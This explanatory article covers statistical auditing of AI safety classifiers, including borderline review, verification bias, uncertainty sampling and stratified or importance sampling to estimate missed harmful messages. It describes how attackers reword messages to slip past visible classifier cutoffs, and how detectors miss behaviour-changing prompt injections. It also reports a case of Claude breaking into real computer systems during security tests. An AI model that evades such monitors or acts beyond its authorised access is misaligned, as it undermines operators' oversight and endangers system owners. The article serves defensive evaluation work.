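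Those scores are less striking than they look because the cutoffs were between 0.004 and 0.028, so any missed attack had to score close to zero. Biswas acknowledges this and checked that the average miss scored below the cutoff by a factor of two to thirty. The low cutoffs also make it hard to define a borderline band. With a cutoff of 0.004, 99% of the ordinary harmless prompts score between zero and the cutoff, so a band wide enough to include the misses would include almost everything. One detector did even worse on instructions that changed a model's behaviour without using harmful language. These attacks tended to score lower than harmless documents, so moving the cutoff couldn't have separated the two.

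A test of calibration can overlook the same misses. On a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, one detector had an overall calibration error of 6.2%, better than the 10% that usually counts as poor, although the average attack scored only about 0.09. The error is averaged over all items, and most of them were harmless. Biswas proves that a group of confidently missed attacks can add no more to the overall calibration error than its share of all items. In the invented service, the 900 misses that scored below 0.2 could add at most 0.09 percentage points. Biswas also reports a calibration error of 90.7% on the attacks alone, but this is harder to interpret because even perfectly calibrated scores would do badly by that measure if some attacks looked just like harmless text.

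### Misuse that other checks missed

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., October 2026) describes a check at Anthropic that doesn't depend on the scores of the company's existing classifiers. Anthropic's Claude models assess each conversation immediately after replying. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

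On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both models miss. At the invented service, the same detection and false positive rates would produce about 9,900 false positives and about 7,200 correct flags.

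Results from actual use are more relevant to an audit. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that one customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. It also describes a group that used Claude to write romance scam scripts on a large scale.

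Neither source gives the scores that other classifiers had assigned to these conversations, so some may have been just below a cutoff. But an audit confined to one classifier's cutoff would have found this misuse only if it scored near that cutoff. Someone judging 200 isolated messages could also easily overlook a pattern that is obvious across one customer's traffic. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's system groups the flags by customer every night and refers accounts with repeated high-priority flags to its safety team.

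Self-assessment may also do better than older classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of harm. 凤凰网 reports that the model still caught at least 80% of financial fraud after researchers removed all examples of it from the training data. In a separate comparison, the largest model caught 96% of violations at a 1% false positive rate, and the smallest caught about 16%. Gaps in training data may therefore matter less as models improve, although the fraud test used a kind of harm the researchers already knew about.

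If a classifier visibly blocks messages, people trying to get around it can see when they have crossed the cutoff and keep rewording until something gets through. When Anthropic tried self-assessment as a live block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, 凤凰网 reports, so the company runs the check silently instead.

People who reword harmful messages to get them past the classifier can affect a borderline review in two ways. Some stop rewording as soon as a message gets through, which leaves many harmful messages just below the cutoff, where reviewers will find them. If the operator then lowers the cutoff, these people may reword a little more, so the change would catch fewer harmful messages than the reviewers predicted. Others disguise their messages so thoroughly that they score far below the range under review, and reviewers won't see them.

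### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this statistical problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so researchers know little about cancer in men below it. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking only the patients with positive results makes a test seem to miss fewer cases than it does and to raise more false alarms. A company that checked only flagged messages would make the same error. It would find 6,500 harmful messages and no misses, so its recall would appear to be 100%. Every harmless message it found would be a false positive, so its false positive rate would also appear to be 100%.

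*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983. For each test result, researchers calculate the proportion of checked patients who have the disease and assume that the same proportion applies to unchecked patients with that result. Suppose the invented service checks all 10,000 flags and a random 1,000 of the 990,000 messages it let through. If reviewers find three harmful messages among the 1,000, the operator estimates that 0.3% of the 990,000, or 2,970, are harmful. The estimated recall is then 69%, close to the true 70.7%.

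The correction becomes unreliable when the check turns up few false negatives. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would contain 2.7 harmful ones on average. A sample with one harmful message would give an estimated recall of 87%, and a sample with five would give 57%. About one sample in fifteen would contain none, and the operator would conclude that the system misses nothing.

A more basic problem is that a borderline review provides no verdicts for messages that scored below 0.7. If the operator applied the 10% harm rate just below the cutoff to every unflagged message, and the 40% rate just above it to every flagged message, they would estimate 99,000 misses and 4,000 catches, for a recall of about 4%. The simple calculation at the start of this section used the same 200 verdicts and gave a recall of 80%.

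### Finding the distant misses

The most dependable way to find misses far from the cutoff is to review a random sample of everything the system let through, because any missed message can be selected, whatever its score or type of harm. Some large platforms publish measures based on random samples. The drawback is that reviewers at the invented service would have to read about 370 unflagged messages for each miss they found. Attenberg and colleagues worked out a harder case, in which one web page in a thousand contains hate speech and the classifier is correct on about 95% of the pages that contain it and about 95% of those that don't. Reviewers would have to check about 20,000 random pages to find one miss, and would also find roughly 1,000 false positives.

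User reports take less work to collect, and they can reveal harms the operator never thought to look for. They work best when a victim notices the harm and has a reason to complain. Attenberg and colleagues note that customers eventually report credit card fraud, but the operator of a hate speech classifier may never hear about the hate speech it passed as harmless. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a scam is even less likely to report the answer.

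A lack of reports is therefore poor evidence that a message was harmless. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots that relied on similar evidence. Only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers accepted the absence of later signs of a clot as evidence that there was none. Using a weaker check for negative results than for positive ones makes a test look more accurate than it is.

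A second detector can search far more material than people can read, even where the first recorded no scores. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages, so a borderline review was impossible because there were no recorded scores. Anthropic later ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human message from the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, most from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

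A review can also miss cases because of which material it searches. When Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered that incident while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, in which a first pass checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, but Claude never reviewed the transcripts that the first pass had ruled out.

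*CorrectGuard* (2026) tested models that predict whether a safety filter's decision was right. The models were good at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be correct, but on new datasets even the best-calibrated combination of model and filter had a gap of about 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. An operator could use such a model to choose cases for review, but couldn't rely on it to estimate the error rate.

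If two detectors made their errors independently, an operator could estimate the first one's recall from the second one's results. For example, if the second finds 3,000 messages that reviewers confirm as harmful, and the first had flagged 2,400 of them, the first one's estimated recall is 80%. But two detectors often catch the same obvious cases and miss the same difficult ones, which makes the estimate too high. Biswas tested three detectors from two companies, and each missed at least 69% of the attacks that changed a model's behaviour without harmful wording. A general-purpose language model given the same job missed 80%. Anthropic's self-assessment isn't fully independent either, since 凤凰网 reports that a stronger Claude model was used to train it for the task. An operator who uses a second detector still needs people to read a random sample of the messages that both detectors let through.

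## What is uncertainty sampling, and does it suit an audit?

Borderline review is a lot like *uncertainty sampling*, a technique developers use to choose which items people should label when training a classifier. In both, people judge items with middling scores instead of a random selection. But their aims differ, and a good training set is usually a poor sample for an audit.

### How uncertainty sampling works

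Uncertainty sampling is a form of *active learning*, in which a partly trained classifier helps to choose its own training examples. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the reasoning behind it: unlabelled data may be abundant while labels are slow and expensive to get, and a classifier that can choose its examples may need fewer of them. Uncertainty sampling is simple and cheap to run, and *LLM on a Budget* (2025) still describes it as the most commonly used strategy. It works as a loop:

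1. People label a small starting set, and the developers train a classifier on it.
2. The classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled items.
3. People label the items about which the classifier is least certain.
4. The developers retrain the classifier on all the labels so far and go back to step 2, until the labelling budget runs out.

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows how much labelling this could save in an ideal case. If items lie along a line, with every harmless item below some unknown point and every harmful item above it, labelling the middle item shows which half contains the point. Labelling the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and each further label halves the range again. About 20 labels chosen this way can locate the point as precisely as a million random ones. In real data, however, harmful and harmless items usually overlap.

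There are three common measures of uncertainty. Here *p*₁ is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely class, and *p*₂ is the probability it gives to the second most likely.

| Measure | Formula | Items to label |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − *p*₁ | highest values |
| Margin | *p*₁ − *p*₂ | lowest values |
| Entropy | −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, summed over all classes | highest values |

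With only two classes, harmful and harmless, the three measures always choose the same items, those whose probability *p* of being harmful is closest to 0.5. If *d* is the distance between *p* and 0.5, least confidence is 0.5 − *d* and the margin is 2*d*. Entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). Its slope is log((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so entropy peaks at 0.5 and falls equally on both sides.

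The measures can rank messages differently when there are more than two classes. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into harassment, violence and neither. It gives one message probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. The first message is more uncertain by the margin measure, because its top two classes are nearly tied, but the second is more uncertain by least confidence and entropy.

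### The original experiment

Lewis and Gale named uncertainty sampling in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (1994). They wanted to train classifiers for rare topics in Associated Press headlines. They pointed out that if one text in 1,000 belongs to a topic, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no examples of it.

The experiment used 319,463 headlines for training and 51,991 for testing, with ten topics that each covered between 0.07% and 0.49% of the training headlines. Each topic started with three labeled examples, and 249 rounds of uncertainty sampling added four more per round, for a total of 999 labels. The experiment compared the results with those of random sampling and *relevance sampling*, which picks the highest-scoring items.

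For six of the ten topics, the 999 labels produced a better classifier on average than all 319,463 did. On headlines about Burma, for example, the F1 was 0.65 with uncertainty sampling, 0.46 with the full training set and 0.20 with relevance sampling. In some cases, random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do equally well. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because more data shouldn't make a classifier worse, and Lewis and Gale suspected that theirs was handling large training sets badly.

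Each round used two headlines that scored just above 0.5 and two that scored just below. This closely resembles a borderline review, but the 0.5 mark was used only to find useful training examples. A separate rule decided whether a headline belonged to a topic, based on how heavily each kind of error was penalized.

### Most uncertain and nearest the cutoff

An operator who uses uncertainty sampling for an audit may review the wrong messages. The most uncertain messages are those with an even chance of being harmful. In the invented service, where the cutoff is 0.8, the harm rate reaches 50% at a score of about 0.87 if it rises linearly between the midpoints of the top two bands. Many tools would instead pick the messages with scores nearest 0.5, which are further from the cutoff and, because the scores aren't calibrated, aren't the most uncertain.

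| Messages reviewed | Score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score nearest 0.5 | 0.5 | about 1% |
| Nearest the cutoff | 0.8 | 10% just below, 40% just above |
| Truly most uncertain | about 0.87 | 50% |

Reviewers who read 200 messages scoring around 0.5 would find about two harmful ones and learn nothing about the messages just above or below the cutoff. If they read messages scoring around 0.87 instead, they would see only messages the system already flags, so the operator couldn't tell whether lowering the cutoff to 0.7 would be worthwhile.

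The most uncertain items are those as likely to be harmful as not. They are nearest the best cutoff only if a miss and a false positive are equally bad, because only then should the harm rate at the cutoff be one half. If a miss is worse, the best cutoff is lower, so the most uncertain items lie above it. If a false positive is worse, they lie below it.

Targeting the real cutoff instead of 0.5 would solve only part of the problem. Uncertainty sampling picks the items closest to the cutoff rather than drawing randomly from a band around it, so items slightly further away have no chance of selection. An audit also needs a fixed classifier and a fixed cutoff, but in uncertainty sampling the classifier changes every round. By the end, many of the labels belong to items that were borderline for an earlier version and may score far from the final version's cutoff.

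### Where it fails in training

Uncertainty sampling can be a poor choice even for training, partly because it can use labels on items that nobody can classify reliably. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, describe this problem in their own method, which divides items into clusters and takes more labels from the mixed ones. If two clusters are the same size, and 5% of the items in one and 50% in the other have the minority label, the method takes ten times as many labels from the evenly mixed cluster. Those labels are wasted if no subdivision of that cluster separates the two kinds of item, while further work on the other cluster might have removed its errors entirely. A moderation team could likewise waste labels on sarcastic insults that its own reviewers disagree about.

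Uncertainty sampling can also fill a whole batch with near-copies of one message, such as a scam sent thousands of times with small changes, because the copies get similar scores. *ActiveAugment* (2026) describes a batch of very similar uncertain items as wasteful and argues that the selection should also be diverse. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from above 0.5 and half from below, partly to limit this repetition. Exact copies have the same score, so they could fill no more than half the batch. *ALTO* (2026), a collection of Arabic, French and Swahili texts on online gender-based violence, chose its first batch purely for variety and later batches for both uncertainty and variety.

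Choosing the sample for variety would make an audit less accurate. If copies of one scam make up 30% of the messages just above the cutoff, they should make up about 30% of the review sample, because they account for that share of what the system does there. A varied sample would include only a few copies and give the wrong harm rate.

The most serious weakness is that uncertainty sampling can overlook a whole type of harm. Dasgupta and Hsu give a simple example, told here in terms of moderation. A classifier has one measurement for each item and must flag everything above some point on the scale. The items fall into four groups, from the lowest measurement to the highest:

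| Share of items | Content |
|---|---|
| 45% | harmless |
| 5% | harmful |
| 5% | harmless in the lower half, harmful in the upper half |
| 45% | harmful |

A small random starting set will probably come entirely from the two large groups. The first boundary then falls between them, in the mixed group, and people label only items from that group afterwards. The classifier eventually divides the mixed group perfectly but lets through the entire small harmful group, for an error rate of 5%. A boundary below the small harmful group would wrongly flag only half of the mixed group, for an error rate of 2.5%. Extra labels never correct the mistake, because the classifier rates the small group as clearly harmless and so nobody checks it.

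Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, found the same failure with real hate speech. Of the 39,565 social media comments they used, about 1.3% were hate speech directed at a religious group. Their starting set had 50 ordinary comments and 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. They then used each strategy to choose 1,000 more comments for labelling in ten rounds, and measured how much of the hate speech against other religions the final classifier caught.

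The classifier caught 2% after least-confidence sampling and 17% after random sampling. The best result, 55%, came from *discriminative active learning*, which ignores the classifier's predictions and picks the items that look least like those already labelled. Over the ten rounds, least-confidence sampling found 69 hateful comments of the kind sought, of which 39% targeted the other religions. Discriminative active learning found 101, of which 94 targeted those religions.

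The starting set doesn't explain all of this. The least-confidence classifier also caught only 10% of the hate speech against Muslims, and when Silcock and Löwe began with examples from every religion, it caught 5% overall. Precision stayed below 20% for every strategy, so none of these classifiers would be fit for use. On an easier task, sorting news articles by topic, least-confidence sampling found 90% of a topic missing from the starting set, compared with 56% for random sampling. The experiments also used a small language model, and a large current one would probably recognise more kinds of hate speech from the start. Uncertainty sampling seems most likely to fail when the harm is rare and hard to define, as many of the harms that safety classifiers look for are.

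### Uncertainty sampling in safety classifiers

For the moderation system that OpenAI described in 2022, Markov and colleagues chose some messages by uncertainty sampling (those scoring nearest 0.5), some for their high scores, and some at random. They then made the selection more varied by adjusting the mixture so that the number of messages chosen from each group grew only with the square root of the group's size. A group 100 times as large as another would supply about 10 times as many messages.

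The test of the mixture began with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran for three rounds. Each round scored 500,000 production samples and added about 2,000 of them to the training set. The procedure was then repeated with purely random selection, and the labels were compared.

| Content | Random selection | Active learning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17 times |
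| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 times |

At these rates, 2,000 random items would contain less than one hateful threat on average, while 2,000 chosen by the mixture would contain about 13. The resulting models improved more in every category, by a factor of up to ten for rare ones. However, the experiment tested only the whole mixture, so it can't show how much of the gain came from uncertainty sampling. Picking items with high scores may well have found most of the extra harmful content.

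More recent projects also combine uncertainty with other ways of choosing examples. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, first added 900 comments that its model had most confidently placed in two under-represented classes, and then 900 with the smallest margins. Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* deals with detecting unsafe advertisements. According to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), a language model labels a large pool, a clustering step finds examples where the two labels overlap, and experts judge only those. The developers retrain the model and repeat the process while tracking its agreement with the experts. The method cut the training data needed by a factor of up to 10,000 with no loss of performance.

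In *General Hazard Detection* (2026), people label the weak cases, and the pipeline accepts the model's own answer as the label wherever its predictions are consistent and highly confident. This saves a great deal of labeling work, but any confident error enters the training data as if it were correct.

Language models can now supply labels, which weakens the original reason for being selective. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used GPT-5-Nano to judge whether replies were safe, and the model's judgments agreed with human labels on 92% of items in one dataset and 93% in another. Labels of that quality may be good enough for much training, but they are harder to use for measuring rare harm, because the 7% or 8% disagreement is several times larger than the invented service's prevalence of 0.92%.

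### Why training labels make a poor test set

If a company also uses the thousands of labels it bought for active learning to measure its classifier, the first problem is that harmful items are far too common among them. If a classifier catches 70% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, its precision would be 71% on items chosen at random from OpenAI's traffic, where 3.4% are harmful, but 98% on the items chosen by active learning, where 40% are harmful.

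The rates would change too. Many of the harmless items in the set were chosen because they scored high or close to 0.5, so the classifier would flag more of them than usual. The classifier has also trained on these items, so it performs better on them than it would on new ones.

Missing types of harm are a worse problem, because they are missing from the test as well. If nobody labelled hate speech against Hindus, a test built from the existing labels won't show that the classifier lets it through. Silcock and Löwe could measure this failure only because the comments they used already had labels for the religion targeted. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006) found evidence that there is no general and efficient way to reduce this bias and work out which classes a classifier has learned.

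Lewis and Gale warned in 1994 that estimating a classifier's effectiveness from a non-random sample would need new methods. In *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification*, Levonian, Lee and colleagues simulated people using a labelling tool and found a trade-off between improving a classifier and getting unbiased estimates of its performance. Statisticians can correct for uneven selection by weighting the sampled items, as Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford do in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*. This doesn't work if the sample always takes the items nearest 0.5, because most items then have no chance of selection.

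The simplest safeguard is to set some labels aside for testing from the start. A team with a mixture like OpenAI's could mark the items it chose at random, record how it drew them and keep them out of training. Markov and his co-authors evaluated their models on a separate set of about 5,500 production samples. But at the rate they found, a purely random set of that size would contain only one or two hateful threats, far too few to measure how many the classifier misses.

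## How can a sample rich in borderline cases give unbiased error rates?

An audit can sample borderline cases far more heavily than other items and still estimate the whole system's error rates correctly. To do this, every item must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the operator must weight the verdicts to undo the uneven sampling.

### Weighting the verdicts

An item's *sampling weight* is one divided by its chance of selection. If reviewers read one in 50 of the messages just below the cutoff, each message they read stands for 50, and each harmful one counts as 50 misses. Let π_i be the chance of selecting message *i*, and let *y*_i be 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimated number of misses is

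misses = Σ *y*_i / π_i

summed over the sampled messages that the system let through. Statisticians call this the *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*. It is *unbiased*, which means that if the operator repeated the sampling many times, the estimates would average out to the true number. A harmful message turns up in a share π_i of those repetitions and adds 1/π_i each time, so on average it adds exactly 1.

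This argument doesn't depend on the classifier's scores, so it holds even if they are badly calibrated. But if the operator of the invented service left out messages scoring below 0.2, the estimates would average 1,800 misses instead of 2,700, however large the sample. Each message's recorded chance of selection must also be the real one, which it no longer is if reviewers skip messages in a language they can't read or add a few that look worrying.

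The simplest design of this kind is *stratified sampling*. The operator divides the messages into groups by score, draws a random sample from each group, and combines the results by group size:

*p̂* = Σ (*N*_h / *N*) × *p̂*_h

Here *N*_h is the number of messages in group *h*, *N* is the total, and *p̂*_h is the share of the group's sample that reviewers found harmful. This is the same estimator as before, because each message in a group has the chance *n*_h / *N*_h of being sampled, where *n*_h is the number of messages labeled in that group. Wei and colleagues point out that using a poor classifier to form the groups doesn't bias the estimate, because people still make the final judgments. It does make the estimate less precise.

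Strictly speaking, the estimated counts are unbiased, but ratios such as recall can be biased. Suppose there are 2,700 misses and the estimate is equally likely to be 1,450 or 3,950, so it is correct on average. With 6,500 catches, the estimated recall is then either 82% or 62%, which averages 72%, while the true recall is 70.7%. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) note in *Needle in a Haystack* that this kind of bias vanishes as the sample grows.

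### Dividing a thousand labels

With a fixed budget, the operator has to decide how many labels each group should get. The variance of the estimated number of misses, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is

variance = Σ *N*_h² × *p*_h(1 − *p*_h) / *n*_h

where *p*_h is the group's true harm rate. Yu, Zhai and Sra (2019), in *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling*, describe an easy way to minimise a variance of this form, which is to hand out the labels one at a time. One more label in group *h* lowers the variance by *N*_h² × *p*_h(1 − *p*_h) / (*n*_h(*n*_h + 1)), so each label should go wherever that reduction is largest. The result is very close to a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman:

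*n*_h is proportional to *N*_h × √(*p*_h(1 − *p*_h))

The square root is the standard deviation of the verdicts in the group. It is highest when half the messages are harmful and zero when all or none of them are, because a single label would then give the verdict for the whole group. Suppose the operator of the invented service can label 1,000 messages to estimate the number of misses.

| Score | Messages | Harm rate | √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Messages × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) | Labels | Sampling weight |
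|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 900,000 | 0.1% | 0.032 | 28,446 | 722 | 1,247 |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 80,000 | 1% | 0.099 | 7,960 | 202 | 396 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10,000 | 10% | 0.3 | 3,000 | 76 | 132 |

A message in the band just below the cutoff is more than nine times as likely to be picked as one in the lowest group. But the band still gets fewer than 8% of the labels, because the lowest group has 90 times as many messages. The lowest group's harm rate is a hundred times lower than the band's, but its standard deviation is only about nine times lower, because the standard deviation falls roughly with the square root of the harm rate.

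The next table compares this division with others. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure of 2,700 misses.

| How the operator divides the labels | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random among unflagged messages | about 909 | about 81 | about 10 | 1,630 |
| In proportion to group size | 909 | 81 | 10 | 1,600 |
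| Equally | 333 | 333 | 334 | 1,630 |
| By Neyman's rule | 722 | 202 | 76 | 1,250 |
| Mostly in the band | 100 | 100 | 800 | 2,960 |

A random sample would need about 1,700 labels to match the precision of Neyman's rule. An operator who used 800 labels in the band would get a much less precise estimate than one who sampled at random. Correct weights would keep the estimate unbiased, but only 100 labels would represent 900,000 messages.

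Even the best division leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose reviewers find one harmful message in the lowest group, two in the middle group and eight in the band. The estimated number of misses is 1,247 + 792 + 1,053, or about 3,090. If they had found none in the lowest group, which happens in nearly half of all such samples, the estimate would have been about 1,850.

Estimating false positives takes far fewer labels. With another 200 labels, 124 for scores of 0.8 to 0.9 and 76 for scores above 0.9, the operator could estimate the number of false positives, which is 3,500, with a standard error of about 280. The operator could also estimate the number of catches from these labels, and would then have all the figures needed to calculate precision, recall and the false positive rate.

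The best way to divide the labels depends on the question. To decide whether to lower the cutoff to 0.7, the operator needs the harm rate in the band, which 76 labels estimate with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. Adding 124 labels there would cut that to 2.1 points but would only reduce the standard error for all misses from 1,250 to 1,220. The same sample can be used for both estimates if the operator recalculates the weights for the band, because each label there would then represent 50 messages instead of 132.

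### When nobody knows the harm rates

Neyman's rule requires the harm rates that the audit is meant to measure, and guessing them from the scores is risky. Suppose the operator believes only one in 100,000 of the lowest-scoring messages is harmful. The rule would then put 206 labels in that group, 577 in the middle and 217 in the band. If the lowest group's true rate is one in 1,000, the standard error is about 2,020, well above the 1,630 for a random sample.

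In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested Neyman's rule on image classifiers, estimating each group's variance from a model's own confidence. The rule sometimes did worse than simple random sampling. On one set of photographs, it assigned too few labels to the images the model was most confident about, which had more errors than that confidence suggested. They recommend dividing labels in proportion to group size unless the predictions are well calibrated, because a proportional division should be at least as precise as random sampling. In the invented service, it gives a standard error of 1,600, which is hardly an improvement on random sampling.

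Another option is to use some of the labels to estimate the variances. Bennett and Carvalho proposed a method in 2010 that adjusts the division of labels among groups as results come in, and Wei and colleagues use a simplified version. Reviewers label a small pilot sample in every group, and the operator estimates the variances from it and divides the remaining labels by Neyman's rule. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (Kumar and Raj, 2016) explains that too small a pilot gives poor variance estimates, while too large a pilot leaves few labels to divide by the rule because most have already been split equally among the groups. Kumar and Raj also tested a version that updates the division repeatedly and found it more precise for the same number of labels.

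A small pilot can mislead when harm is rare. A pilot of 50 messages from the lowest group would contain nothing harmful 95% of the time. The estimated variance would then be zero, and the rule would assign no more labels to that group. With only 50 labels for 900,000 messages, the standard error would exceed 4,000. Wei and colleagues guard against this by adding one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each group's results. If the pilot finds nothing harmful in the two lower groups and five harmful messages in the band, this adjustment leads to about 872 labels in the lowest group, 78 in the middle and 50 in the band. The standard error is then about 1,390, which is higher than with the ideal allocation but lower than with a random sample.

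Reusing the pilot labels in the final estimate can also introduce a small bias, because the pilot results affect how much more the operator samples. If sampling stops when the pilot turns up no harmful messages but continues when it turns up one, estimates of zero are never corrected, while high estimates tend to fall as more labels come in. The estimate is therefore too low on average. An operator can avoid this by using the pilot only for planning and estimating the error rates from fresh labels in every group.

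Yu and colleagues proved that, with *k* groups and *n* labels, not knowing the variances adds variance of the order of *k* log *n* / *n*² to the estimates from their two methods, while the unavoidable variance falls only as 1/*n*. The extra variance is therefore negligible in a large audit. The result is less reassuring for a small audit of very rare harm, which may end before reviewers have seen a single harmful item in the largest group.

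### Giving each item its own chance

The operator can also skip the groups and give every item its own chance of selection, a method called *importance sampling*. Sawade and colleagues worked out the best chances for estimating a model's average error in *Active Risk Estimation* (2010):

*q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*) × √( Σ (ℓ(*x*, *y*) − *R*)² × *p*(*y*|*x*) )

where the sum runs over the possible labels *y*, here harmful and harmless. The term *p*(*x*) is how common item *x* is, and it is equal for every message when the operator draws from a fixed list. The loss ℓ(*x*, *y*) is 1 if the system's decision is wrong for that label and 0 if it is right. *R* is the overall error rate, which the audit is trying to estimate, and *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the item's true label is *y*. The square root therefore measures how far the item's loss is likely to be from the average loss.

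If *e* is the probability that the decision on an item is wrong, the square root simplifies to √(*R*² + (1 − 2*R*)*e*). Among the unflagged messages of the invented service, *R* is 0.27%. A message in the band, where *e* is 10%, should be about ten times as likely to be picked as one in the lowest group, where *e* is 0.1%, which is close to the ratio under Neyman's rule. Because *R* is above zero, even an item with no apparent chance of being an error can still be picked.

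When the overall error rate is below 50%, the formula favours the items most likely to be errors, unlike uncertainty sampling, which favours those that are hardest to call. The chance of selection keeps rising as *e* goes from 50% to 100%. Under stratified sampling, a group made up entirely of errors would need only one label. But importance sampling leaves to chance how many items come from each part of the list, so it has to sample likely errors often to keep that variation down.

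In practice, *R* and *e* are guesses based on the model's scores, and they can be badly wrong when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose the operator assumes that *e* is zero for every message scoring below 0.2. About 181 of 1,000 draws would then come from that group, each with a weight of about 5,000. Most samples would contain no harmful message from the group and would give an estimate of around 1,800 misses. In the other samples, each harmful message from the group would add about 5,000 to the estimate, and 5,000 is already nearly twice the true total. The estimates would still be correct on average, but a single estimate would be of little use.

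One protection is to choose part of the sample completely at random. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest such a mixture for operators who may want to reuse the labels to estimate other measures. If the operator picked a fifth of the sample at random, the weight in the lowest group would fall from about 5,000 to 2,800.

Marchant and Rubinstein also update the sampling chances as labels arrive, a method called *adaptive importance sampling*. The initial chances are based on the classifier's scores. After reviewers label each batch, the program updates its estimate of how likely items in each score range are to be harmful, sets new chances, and draws the next batch. It uses labels from one range to inform its estimates for neighbouring ranges, so a surprising find also increases sampling in the ranges beside it. The final estimate stays valid because each label keeps the weight calculated from the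 chances that applied when its item was drawn.

*Active testing* is a related method in which no item is labelled twice. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Active Testing* (2021). A second model, called a surrogate, predicts where the model under test is likely to be wrong, and the next label goes to one of those items with high probability. Each pick removes an item from the pool, which changes the chances of all the others, so simply dividing by the latest chance gives a biased answer. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) derived a correction in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*. With *N* items in the pool and *M* labels in total, the item picked at step *m* gets the weight

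*v*_m = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*_m) − 1)

where *q*_m is the chance that the item had at that step. The estimated error rate is the average of the weighted losses. If every remaining item was equally likely, *q*_m is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. An item picked early from a large pool, with twice the average chance, gets a weight of about a half. If reviewers end up labelling the entire pool, all the weights are 1, as they should be. The correction matters most for small pools, such as a few hundred messages in one language near the cutoff.

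### Using the model's own answers

All of these methods discard what a model predicts about the items nobody labels. The *difference estimator*, which Fogliato and colleagues also tested, makes use of those predictions:

*p̂* = (1/*N*) × [ Σ *f*_i over all items + Σ (*y*_i − *f*_i)/π_i over labelled items ]

Here *f*_i is the predicted probability that item *i* is harmful. The first sum is the figure the operator would report if they trusted the model completely. The second uses human verdicts to estimate how far that figure is off. If the model predicts 3,500 misses and the weighted corrections total −800, the estimate is 2,700. This estimate is unbiased even if the model predicts poorly, provided the predictions don't depend on the sampled verdicts.

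In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès combine this correction with uneven sampling. People are more likely to label items for which the model's prediction is probably far from the truth, and the estimate relies on the model's predictions for the rest. Every item has some chance of being labeled, so the corrections can still reveal errors the model makes with high confidence. This suits an audit in which a language model can judge every message but people can check only a thousand.

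Good predictions matter for precision, though. Fogliato and colleagues found that with uncalibrated predictions, the difference estimator was sometimes much less precise than an estimator that ignored the model. Once they had calibrated the predictions on labelled data, it was never less precise. With stratified sampling, it improved precision very little, because the strata already contained most of the information in the predictions.

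### How many labels these methods save

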